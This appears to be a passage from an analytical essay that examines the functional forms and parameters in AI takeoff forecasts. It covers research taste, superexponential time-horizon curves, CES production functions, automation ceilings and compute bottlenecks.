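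Rules like these are easy to inspect and argue with, but they are blunt. Hardware automation should matter most when a company has plenty of capable AIs and too few chips, yet Halstead's cap applies equally to every simulation. The numbers are also guesses. Lifland has one encouraging precedent, because he didn't fully trust the AI 2027 model either. He forecast the superhuman coder for 2030 when the model's date was December 2028, and he now thinks his own date looks more accurate.

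In August 2026 the modellers added a serial delay that they had previously left out, the training run, and this made takeoff somewhat slower in the model. The change mildly supports Halstead's suspicion that other serial delays are missing.

### Are coding and research taste one variable or two?

A model can also leave something out by merging it with something else. Kwa's model combines coding and research taste, which the AI Futures Model treats separately. A separate variable for taste is useful if the two skills can improve at different speeds and the forecast depends on the difference.

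The most direct evidence comes from a test that holds coding ability fixed. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. These models could only propose experiments and interpret the results. The same coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, implemented every experiment, including those proposed by 24 human experts. Each attempt could use one H100 (a data-centre chip) for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn then measured how much computation each AI needed to reach a given score, compared with the best human attempt. An AI that needed half as much computation has a multiplier of 2.

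With the same coder, GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03 and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 2.3 (95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Good coding doesn't make up for poorly chosen experiments, so taste should be a separate term in the equation for research output.

A modeller could still calculate taste from general capability and avoid a separate forecast for it. In these results the two do rise together, but not at a constant rate. Until December 2025 the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6 points. In calendar time, the doubling went from 14 months to 3. A model that fixed the relationship in 2025 would have badly underestimated taste in 2026. (The acceleration appears only in how quickly AIs reach a given score. Their final scores improved at a steady pace.)

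When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how fast taste improves into the AI Futures Model and left Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. Lifland, who had seen preliminary results, raised his own parameter for the speed of improvement in taste only from 2.1 to 2.3.

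Tests of whole research projects are harder to interpret, because an AI can fail through poor taste or by carrying out ideas badly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Poor taste may explain some of the shortfall, but newer models that already knew about the technique also fell short of the paper's score. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck too.

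*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) found a clearer gap between agents' engineering and research abilities. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if AI's coding ability had advanced further than its research taste.

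It may seem odd that AIs beat experts in one test and got almost nowhere in the other. In TasteVal, however, somebody else had chosen the problem, and the AI could check its score as it went. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. They also looked for originality in 540 of the AIs' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. (None of the human experts' submissions had one either.)

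Taste may itself be more than one variable. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans.

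*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests the opposite weakness. The AIs it tested matched human researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, the study scored proposals by their resemblance to what people later published, which would penalise a good idea that nobody else had.

This matters for the AI Futures Model because Jaffe and Sherburn had to assume that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the part they did measure. If problem choice is improving more slowly, they note, their forecasting results are upper bounds. Adding a variable for problem choice to the model would be easy, but estimating its growth rate would take repeated measurements of how well successive AI systems choose problems.

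## Checking the shape of the growth curve

After choosing the variables, a modeller has to decide how each one grows by choosing a functional form, the type of equation linking two quantities. Curves that nearly match over the past few years can give dates decades apart for the same future event, so the form is worth checking at least as carefully as the numbers that go into it.

The simpler of the two AI 2027 methods is a good test case. In it, the best AI's 80% time horizon grows from 15 minutes in 2025 to whatever length the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a superexponential curve a little under half the weight and an exponential one about as much. The model then adds a speedup from AI-assisted research to every curve, so even its "exponential" runs grow faster than exponentially in calendar time. The calculations below leave out that speedup to show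 the effect of the curve alone.

### Deriving the AI 2027 curve

On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. titotal turned this rule into an equation. If the first doubling takes a time T, the second takes 0.9T, the third takes 0.81T, and the total is a geometric series:

time for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time can never exceed 10T. The forecasters' central value for T was 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

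On this curve, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months and falls by a tenth of the time elapsed, or 1.2 months per year, so it reaches zero after 3.75 years. This result doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the superhuman coder threshold.

Rearranging the equation gives the horizon t months after the start:

H(t) = H(0) × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. Beyond that the formula gives meaningless results. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number. Mowshowitz partly defends the model in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* and considers nonsensical results after a singularity an acceptable failure. That seems fair, because the simulation stops using the curve once the horizon reaches the threshold. The curve's behaviour before 45 months is more of a problem.

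### Entering an absurd starting point

A quick way to test a functional form is to enter an absurd value and see whether the answer becomes absurd too. The table uses Lifland's threshold of ten years and counts each year as 2,000 working hours.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time on the superexponential curve | Time on an exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months |
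| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 45 months | 234 months |

Making the AI's starting time horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the superhuman coder by eight months on the superexponential curve, but by more than 13 years on the exponential one.

A Reddit user, mambo-12345, had already tried 15 nanoseconds in the published simulation, with the research speedup switched on. According to titotal, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The median was 2035, presumably because so many runs used other curves.

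The test shows that the equation ties the doubling time to the start of the forecast rather than to the AI's ability. The first doubling takes 4.5 months whether the horizon grows from 15 to 30 minutes or from 15 to 30 nanoseconds. But the reasons for expecting acceleration all concern ability, such as the skills that long tasks need. A user who changes only the starting horizon therefore unknowingly also changes the task length at which a doubling takes 4.5 months.

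The forecasters reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, so that the AI's horizon still takes 4.5 months to double once it reaches 15 minutes. By that rule, an AI starting at 15 nanoseconds would need 16 years for its first doubling and about 159 years to reach 15 minutes. This keeps the curve plausible, but only if the user knows the rule, because the two numbers are separate inputs. Mowshowitz suggests phasing in the superexponential effect only when horizons are at least minutes long, and notes that the forecasters always started from 15 minutes anyway.

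The same flaw affects realistic changes. Suppose the best AI has a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, which puts it one doubling ahead. Changing only the starting horizon makes the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder 0.9 months earlier. Also setting the next doubling to take 4.05 months, as the curve implies, makes it 4.5 months earlier. Someone who raises the starting horizon but leaves the doubling time alone will therefore see only a fifth of the effect.

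### Two curves through the same points

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's time horizon data, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the AI 2027 curve, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4% per doubling. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", is an exponential with an extra term for time squared. The difference in fit was negligible, and both curves fitted better than the ones the forecasters had used. Yet by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

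The number of doublings per year helps explain how this can happen. On the AI 2027 curve, this rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the horizon becomes infinite, while on quadexp it rises linearly. With titotal's fitted values, the rate rises 2.3-fold between 2019 and 2025 on the AI 2027 curve and 2.2-fold on quadexp. Over the next 4.6 years, it rises to infinity on the AI 2027 curve and by about 40% on quadexp. All the data came from the earlier period, in which the curves are nearly the same.

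Determining the shape of the growth curve takes later data or a good argument about why horizons grow. The METR data had only 11 points, and a cleverer fit to them would not have been enough. The AI 2027 forecasters agreed with this part of the critique and said they liked it.

METR made its own comparison, using AIs released up to March 2025, and found that an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is only weak evidence against the AI 2027 curve. Both that curve and a hyperbola reach infinity at a finite date, but an ordinary hyperbola accelerates much faster, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before rather than 10% less time.

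METR also rejects a logistic curve, because it sees no sign that growth is slowing. But it notes that the early part of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimated ceilings. An approaching plateau could therefore be as hard to detect in these data as an approaching explosion.

### The argument from infinite horizons

The forecasters prefer the superexponential curve mainly for theoretical reasons. Their main argument, which the AI Futures Project repeats for its newer model, starts from the far end of the curve:

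1. At some point an AI will be better than humans at coding tasks of every length.
2. There is then no length at which it starts to fail, so its time horizon is infinite.
3. Developers will reach this AI with a finite amount of effective compute.
4. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must become superexponential before then.

The second of these is probably the weakest. METR's time horizon depends on how often the AI succeeds, not on whether it beats people. Suppose people complete 30% of year-long tasks and an AI completes 60%. The AI outperforms them, but its 80% horizon is less than a year. The original AI 2027 write-up conceded the point and added that human success rates also fall as tasks get longer. titotal noted that this was the only argument for a curve that reaches infinity, and that the forecasters would not endorse it.

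They have since become more confident. Lifland now thinks they should have given superexponential growth more weight, and supports the second step with a thought experiment about human coders sped up a hundredfold. Such a coder could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for a task. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, which is above the 80% bar for a task of any length. But this assumes that the attempts fail independently and that the coder can tell which one succeeded. On a long, open-ended project, a coder who misunderstands the aim could easily repeat that mistake in every attempt.

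*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than the humans METR timed. An AI that beats people at every task length has an infinite horizon on this measure by definition. The measure has doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. However, the AI 2027 model doesn't extrapolate this measure, so it can't show that METR's horizon will become infinite.

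Even if all four steps hold, they don't establish when the acceleration begins. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. The forecasters accept that this is conceivable, though their best guess is a more gradual change. Suppose every doubling takes 4.5 months until the horizon reaches a 40-hour week, and only then does each doubling start to take 10% less time than the last. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years then takes about 60 months instead of 37.

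Lifland's intuition is that substantial acceleration starts at tasks that take between a few weeks and a few months. He estimated how hard different doublings would be without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. The estimates implied that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He kept the curve because he hadn't found a better equation that was about as simple. Wanting a simple equation is reasonable, but this one makes the curve accelerate earlier than he expects.

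### The argument from shared skills

The other argument is that long tasks have more in common than short ones. A one-minute task mostly depends on knowing some particular thing, while a task that takes months depends on repeatedly planning, dividing the work into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills should get better at all long tasks more or less together. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should therefore take less progress than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

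The AI 2027 write-up suggested that the step from one week to one year might be about half as hard as the step from one hour to one week. titotal counts roughly six doublings in each step, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so the guess agrees with the 10% figure. But titotal doubts the guess, because an amateur can often get through a week's job by following tutorials, whereas a year's job requires somebody with years of experience. AIs also have far more worked examples of short tasks to train on.

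Mowshowitz sides with the forecasters here. He argues that somebody who can reliably sustain an effort for a year has solved most of the difficulties of sustaining it for ten. People find ten years harder largely because they age and their priorities change, which wouldn't apply to an AI. He sees compounding errors as the obstacle, but thinks it goes away if the system can recover from its failures.

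Mowshowitz's condition is demanding. If an AI makes unrecoverable errors at a constant rate per hour of task, doubling its horizon requires halving that rate, and the horizon is infinite only if the rate reaches zero. The argument from shared skills works only if each halving is easier than the last. In most engineering the last few errors are the hardest to remove, but Mowshowitz could reply that one general skill, catching one's own mistakes, removes many kinds of error at once.

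Fithian's reanalysis partly tests whether doublings get easier as tasks get longer. If they did, his curve of difficulty for AIs against human completion time would flatten at the long end. He found only one nearly flat stretch, between 2 and 30 minutes. This is weak evidence against acceleration at the task lengths METR has tested, and it has no bearing on tasks that take months.

The forecasters also argued that AI companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them, and that this made the trend more superexponential. titotal pointed out that it does the opposite. If the older models sat finished for months before release, the real gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest, and progress was slower. The forecasters later agreed to drop the argument, and Mowshowitz also agreed with titotal.

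### Making the shape adjustable

In the original model, every superexponential run used the same 10% reduction. titotal called it crazy to allow no uncertainty about one of the most influential numbers in the model. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for this called the "doubling difficulty growth factor", here called d. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as much progress in effective compute as the one before. If d is 0.9, the curve has the old shape, if it is 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, doublings get harder. Lifland's median for d is 0.92.

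Making the shape a parameter made its influence easy to measure. In the METR note on his smaller model, Kwa reports that changing the shape parameter d alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found that switching to a pure exponential, with his other parameters unchanged, delayed his forecast by five years to 2034. With METR's more recent measurement of a faster doubling time, about four months, the exponential gave 2030.

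The toy calculation in the next table helps explain why d matters so much. It starts from a 15-minute horizon and a first doubling of 4.5 months, and treats d as a ratio of calendar times. It uses both forecasters' thresholds, which are 1.5 months (about 250 working hours) for Jurkovic and ten years (20,000 working hours) for Lifland.

| d | Months to 250 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Difference |
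|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 37 | 8 |
| 0.92 | 32 | 42 | 10 |
| 1 | 45 | 73 | 28 |
| 1.05 | 56 | 109 | 53 |
| 1.1 | 71 | 168 | 96 |

Moving d from 0.9 to 1.1 delays the date at Lifland's threshold by almost 11 years. The last column may matter even more. The two forecasters' thresholds differ 80-fold, and the shape of the curve determines whether this disagreement is trivial or enormous. A modeller who fixed d at 0.8 and varied the threshold would find that the threshold hardly matters on that curve, but would be badly wrong to conclude the same about an exponential.

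Even the newer model keeps d fixed throughout a run, so it still can't represent steady growth followed by acceleration at longer horizons, which is what Lifland's intuition suggests. Kwa left time horizon out of his own model because he suspects it is too poorly defined for anyone to determine d.

### What the latest time horizons show

Horizons have grown faster in recent years. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, the horizon still doubled every 196 days over the whole period, but the points lay slightly further from a straight line. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit for the period after 2023 had a doubling time of about 129 days by October 2026, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158.

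A superexponential curve would produce a falling doubling time, but a single switch to a faster exponential around 2024 would look much the same. The AI 2027 curve, extended back to January 2024 and forward to spring 2026, has an average doubling time of about 145 days. Both that average and a constant doubling time of 129 days fall inside METR's interval. Separate doubling times for 2025 and 2026 would be more useful for telling the two apart, since they differ by about 37 days on the AI 2027 curve.

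Kokotajlo prefers the superexponential on theoretical grounds, but he leaned against reading the recent speedup as evidence for it. Progress also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. He also suggested that the speedup came from companies scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), starting around 2024. They can't keep increasing it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute, so he expected growth to fall back towards the long-run average.

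AI's own help with research is another possible cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The study also found that more than half of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. Both the AI 2027 model and the AI Futures Model represent that effect separately, so a modeller who also lowered d because of it would count it twice.

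People sometimes try to settle the question with a single new result. In *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. One commenter called this strong evidence against the superexponential model because a graph on the AI 2027 website showed four hours by the end of that year. But titotal had established that the graph didn't come from the model, and the forecasters later found a bug in the code that drew it.

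The model's two curves barely differ that early. The table shows the horizon on each curve, assuming that both start at 15 minutes and take 4.5 months to double for the first time.

| Months after the start | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 65 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 18 | 7 hours | 4 hours |
| 30 | 344 hours | 25 hours |

A low score in the first year would be evidence that the doubling time is longer than 4.5 months, whichever shape is right. The curves differ by a factor of two only after about 19 months, or late 2026 for a forecast starting in spring 2025.

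The possible measurement error is also about a factor of two. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that shifted every horizon by the same factor would not change the curve's shape. However, METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would change the shape, and the reanalysis couldn't test for this. In that case, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the plot shows.

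The data are weakest for the longest tasks, where the curves separate. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Metavert adds that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, which inflates the longest horizons and could make a steady trend look like an accelerating one.

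In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the AI 2027 scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. The gap is mostly one of level, since a constant ratio between horizons on benchmark tasks and real ones wouldn't change the curve's shape. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. This bears more directly on growth, but four months covers only about one doubling, which isn't enough to measure a change in the doubling time.

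Naam also addresses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would greatly affect an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an AI must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth of long tasks are impossible, no AI can have an infinite 80% horizon on them.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and time. That might make it impossible to tell whether horizons were accelerating towards infinity or still growing steadily. METR hasn't given up yet. Citing the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, Newsroom America reported continued exponential growth in some capabilities. This is mild evidence against a sharp acceleration so far, but it doesn't rule out the AI 2027 curve, whose doubling time shrinks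 by only 1.2 months a year.

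## Checking how labour, compute and automation combine

Most of these models combine several inputs, such as researchers and chips. The equation that combines them determines what happens when one input becomes plentiful and the others don't. Automation would create that imbalance in AI research, because better software can multiply a company's automated researchers much faster than the company can get new chips.

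### Three ways to combine two inputs

A production function is an equation that turns inputs into output. Suppose research output R depends on labour L and computing power C, and that all three equal 1 today. The usual candidates are:

- Perfect complements: R = min(L, C). The scarcer input sets the output, so a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips achieve nothing extra.
- Cobb–Douglas: R = L^a × C^(1 − a). If a is one half, a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times the output, and there is no limit to what still more of them could do.
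- Constant elasticity of substitution (CES): R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ). The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other.

The CES formula becomes Cobb–Douglas as ρ approaches zero, and perfect complements as ρ falls towards minus infinity. Some papers report the elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1 − ρ), instead of ρ. It is 1 for Cobb–Douglas, below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

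You can quickly test any such equation by letting one input grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero as labour (L) grows, so output levels off. The table shows research output as labour grows while computing power stays fixed, with a = 1/2.

| Labour | Cobb–Douglas (ρ = 0) | CES, ρ = −0.15 | CES, ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
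| 1 million times | 1,000 | 46 | 24 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 102 | 32 |

Moving ρ from −0.15 to −0.2 hardly changes the result with ten times the labour, but it cuts the limit by two thirds. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* also gives a limit of about 30 for ρ = −0.2. Nobody can measure ρ precisely enough to choose between these limits.

In METR's note, Kwa says he asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model, whose median ρ is −0.15, didn't use Cobb–Douglas as Kwa's own model does. Lifland objected, roughly, that Cobb–Douglas allows infinite progress if computing power becomes infinite and the staff stays the same. Kwa finds that less absurd than it sounds, since he thinks infinite computing power would get developers to superintelligence within days or weeks. He adds that the choice hardly affects his forecast, because the ratio of labour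 to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

The table mostly supports him. Within that range, the CES formula with ρ at −0.15 gives at most a third less output than Cobb–Douglas. But for a millionfold increase in labour, which a takeoff model might well have to handle, Cobb–Douglas gives more than twenty times as much output as CES.

### When AI takes over some of the tasks

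The same formulas can combine research tasks, with one input for each task. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the tasks instantly and at no cost. As in Kwa's model, people move to the rest, so each remaining task gets 1 / (1 − f) times as many of them. With no substitution between tasks, output rises by the same factor:

speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs that they can only partly speed up.

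With a negative CES exponent, plentiful work on the automated tasks makes up for some of the shortage elsewhere. An unlimited input raised to a negative power is zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum in the brackets. The remaining tasks contribute (1 − f) × (1 / (1 − f))^ρ. Raising that to the power 1/ρ gives

speedup = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

The AI Futures Model uses an exponent of about −2 between coding tasks, which makes the speedup (1 − f)^(−1.5).

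| Tasks automated | No substitution | CES, ρ = −2 | CES, ρ = −0.65 | Cobb–Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 5.8 | No limit |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 345 | No limit |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | About 120,000 | No limit |

Cobb–Douglas puts no limit on output even if AI takes over only 1% of the tasks, which is a good reason not to use it when some tasks are free. The −0.65 column uses GATE's default exponent for tasks across the whole economy. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how little such bottlenecks restrained growth in GATE, but judging by the column, −0.65 seems to be a weak restraint.

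A speedup in labour can produce a much smaller speedup in research. In Kwa's model, labour enters research output with an exponent of about 0.21, so ten times the labour raises output by a factor of 1.6, and 32 times would raise it by a factor of 2.1. At 90% automation, his choice to allow no substitution between tasks lowers research output by only about a fifth, although its effect looks drastic in the table. The reduction would be much larger in a model that gave labour a larger exponent.

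The assumption that AI labour uses no compute also needs checking, because AI workers run on chips that a company could otherwise use for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

### Whether automation ever reaches 100%

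Under Amdahl's law, going from 99% to 99.9% automation speeds up work tenfold, as much as going from zero to 90%. A model's results therefore depend heavily on how it treats the last few tasks. The AI Futures Model's default automation ceiling of 105% lets AI automate all of them, while Kwa's ceiling of 100% doesn't.

Raising the ceiling by five percentage points makes little difference at first. At the effective compute where a curve with a 100% ceiling reaches 50%, an otherwise identical curve with a 105% ceiling reaches 52.5%. Further along, the figures are 90% and 94.5%, which under Amdahl's law means speedups of 10 and 18. By the time the lower curve reaches 95.2%, for a speedup of 21, the higher one is at 100% and the formula gives infinity. (The AI Futures Model itself doesn't, because its AI coders have a finite speed and still need computing power for experiments.)

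Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary, but it affects when the model predicts full automation. With 1/v at 2.1, which puts the curve's slope inside Kwa's range, lowering the ceiling from 105% to 101% means full automation takes 29 times as much effective compute. At the growth rates Kwa enters for early 2026, that is a delay of about 16 months. It's hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish a ceiling of 101% from one of 105%, since nobody can observe an AI doing more than all of the coding.

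Kwa's own ceiling is less restrictive than it sounds, because the speedup in his model has no ceiling. Putting his curve into Amdahl's law gives

speedup = 1 + (C × S / E)^v

which keeps rising with effective compute. People never leave the process, but each of them accounts for an ever larger amount of AI work.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also lets the share of tasks that only humans can do shrink without disappearing. It uses one parameter for how fast that share shrinks as technology improves, and another for how much more AI research each chip can support. Separating them is useful because if an AI can't choose a research question, running more copies of it won't add that ability. But the model covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves out shortages of chips for experiments or training.

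### When progress accelerates without more chips

A software intelligence explosion is software progress that keeps speeding up even though the supply of chips is fixed. Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers a company can run is proportional to its software efficiency S. Then

S′ = k × S^λ × S^(1 − β)

where k is a constant, λ is the returns to extra researchers, and β is how quickly software gets harder to improve, as in Kwa's model. Dividing by S gives a growth rate of k × S^(λ − β). It rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

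Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, r = λ / β, with an explosion if r is above 1. On a steady path, software doubles r times for every doubling of research effort. The ratio is central to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. The paper also places software's limit somewhere between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the point where AI takes over the research, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

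*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, taken from a working paper by Chan and colleagues. These values make r about 1.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many fit into 19 months. That total is the sum of a geometric series like the one behind the AI 2027 curve, except that here the shortening follows from assumptions about research.

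The analysis so far does not include a need for computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) add computing power for experiments, hold it fixed, and work out the conditions under which an explosion still happens. The table gives their conditions in the notation used here.

| Labour and computing power are | Condition for an explosion | With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 |
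|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | λ > β | Explosion |
| Cobb–Douglas | λ × labour's exponent > β | Only if labour's exponent is above 0.72 |
| Complements | β < 0 | No explosion |

The same two numbers can therefore imply an explosion or rule one out, depending on the formula. Kwa's range for labour's share of the returns goes up to only 0.35, far below 0.72. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because each discovery would then make the next one easier, and human researchers alone could set off an explosion.

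Growth can accelerate temporarily even where the complements row has a "no". Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.3, and labour and computing power start with equal weight. With ρ at −0.15, growth keeps accelerating until AI labour has grown about 280-fold, by which time software is improving 1.7 times as fast as at the start. With ρ at −2, acceleration stops after a 1.5-fold increase in AI labour, and growth peaks only 4% above its starting rate. Cunningham and colleagues call temporary accelerations "growth spurts". A forecaster should ask how long an acceleration lasts as well as whether it continues forever.

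The AI Futures Model treats labour and computing power as complements, yet it can still produce an explosion because of how research taste enters the equations. Coding labour is an input to the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function, so a shortage of computing power limits the effect of extra coders. But research taste multiplies the function's output, so better taste gets more out of the same experiments, at least until AI nears the limits of intelligence.

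AI Futures Project calls an explosion of this kind a "taste-only singularity". It occurred in 38% of the December 2025 simulations with Lifland's parameters. Whether it occurs depends on how fast taste improves compared with how fast ideas get harder to find, and on how much better the top researchers' experiments are than the median researcher's. In the median case, with better taste alone, each doubling of AI's effect on research took 20% longer than the one before, so any further acceleration had to come from coding or more chips.

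A modeller who doubts these results should first ask whether taste belongs outside the brackets, as a multiplier. If good judgment helps mainly by avoiding wasted experiments, its benefit should level off as there is less waste left to avoid. If it also leads to discoveries that no number of ordinary experiments would produce, multiplying by taste is easier to defend.

Kwa's equations rule out an explosion only in combination with his parameter ranges. With staff and chips fixed, growth in his model accelerates only if α × v × f is greater than β. Within his ranges, α × v is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3. A user who lowered β to 0.1 could get an explosion from the supposedly conservative model.

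### Estimates of substitution between chips and researchers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity of substitution. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if researchers become more expensive relative to computing power, and companies respond by using much more computing power per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

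Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and companies used far more of it per researcher. These changes give an estimated elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes. But AI models were also growing, and so were the experiments needed to improve them. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a version that replaces computing power with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than researchers' wages. The estimate fell to −0.10. In theory the elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

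| Test | Elasticity with raw computing power | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing computing power | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test, and for near-frontier experiments they are. With raw computing power, however, the different pricing method gives 0.89, which is on the complements side of 1 but only about one standard error below it. The estimate from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1.

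The near-frontier estimate has a worse problem because, lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much compute as training at every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is then essentially constant for a decade, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumed ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%, which makes the ratio of research to training nine to one instead of one to three. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, neither estimate of the elasticity would be affected, but a ratio that changed over time would affect both.

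Even so, the near-frontier version probably describes the bottleneck argument better. If researchers and raw computing power were strong complements, companies whose chips multiplied much faster than their staff should have more chips than their staff have time to use. Yet these companies keep buying chips, which would be explained if their experiments are growing and each one needs more computing power.

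Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or, as a cheaper option, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Ho and Whitfill also argue, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that the existing data are too shaky to settle the matter.

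Effective compute is a production function too, and a generous one. Because it is a simple product, enough progress in algorithms can make up for any shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have mostly helped large training runs. As an extreme alternative, they consider

capability = min(A, T) × T

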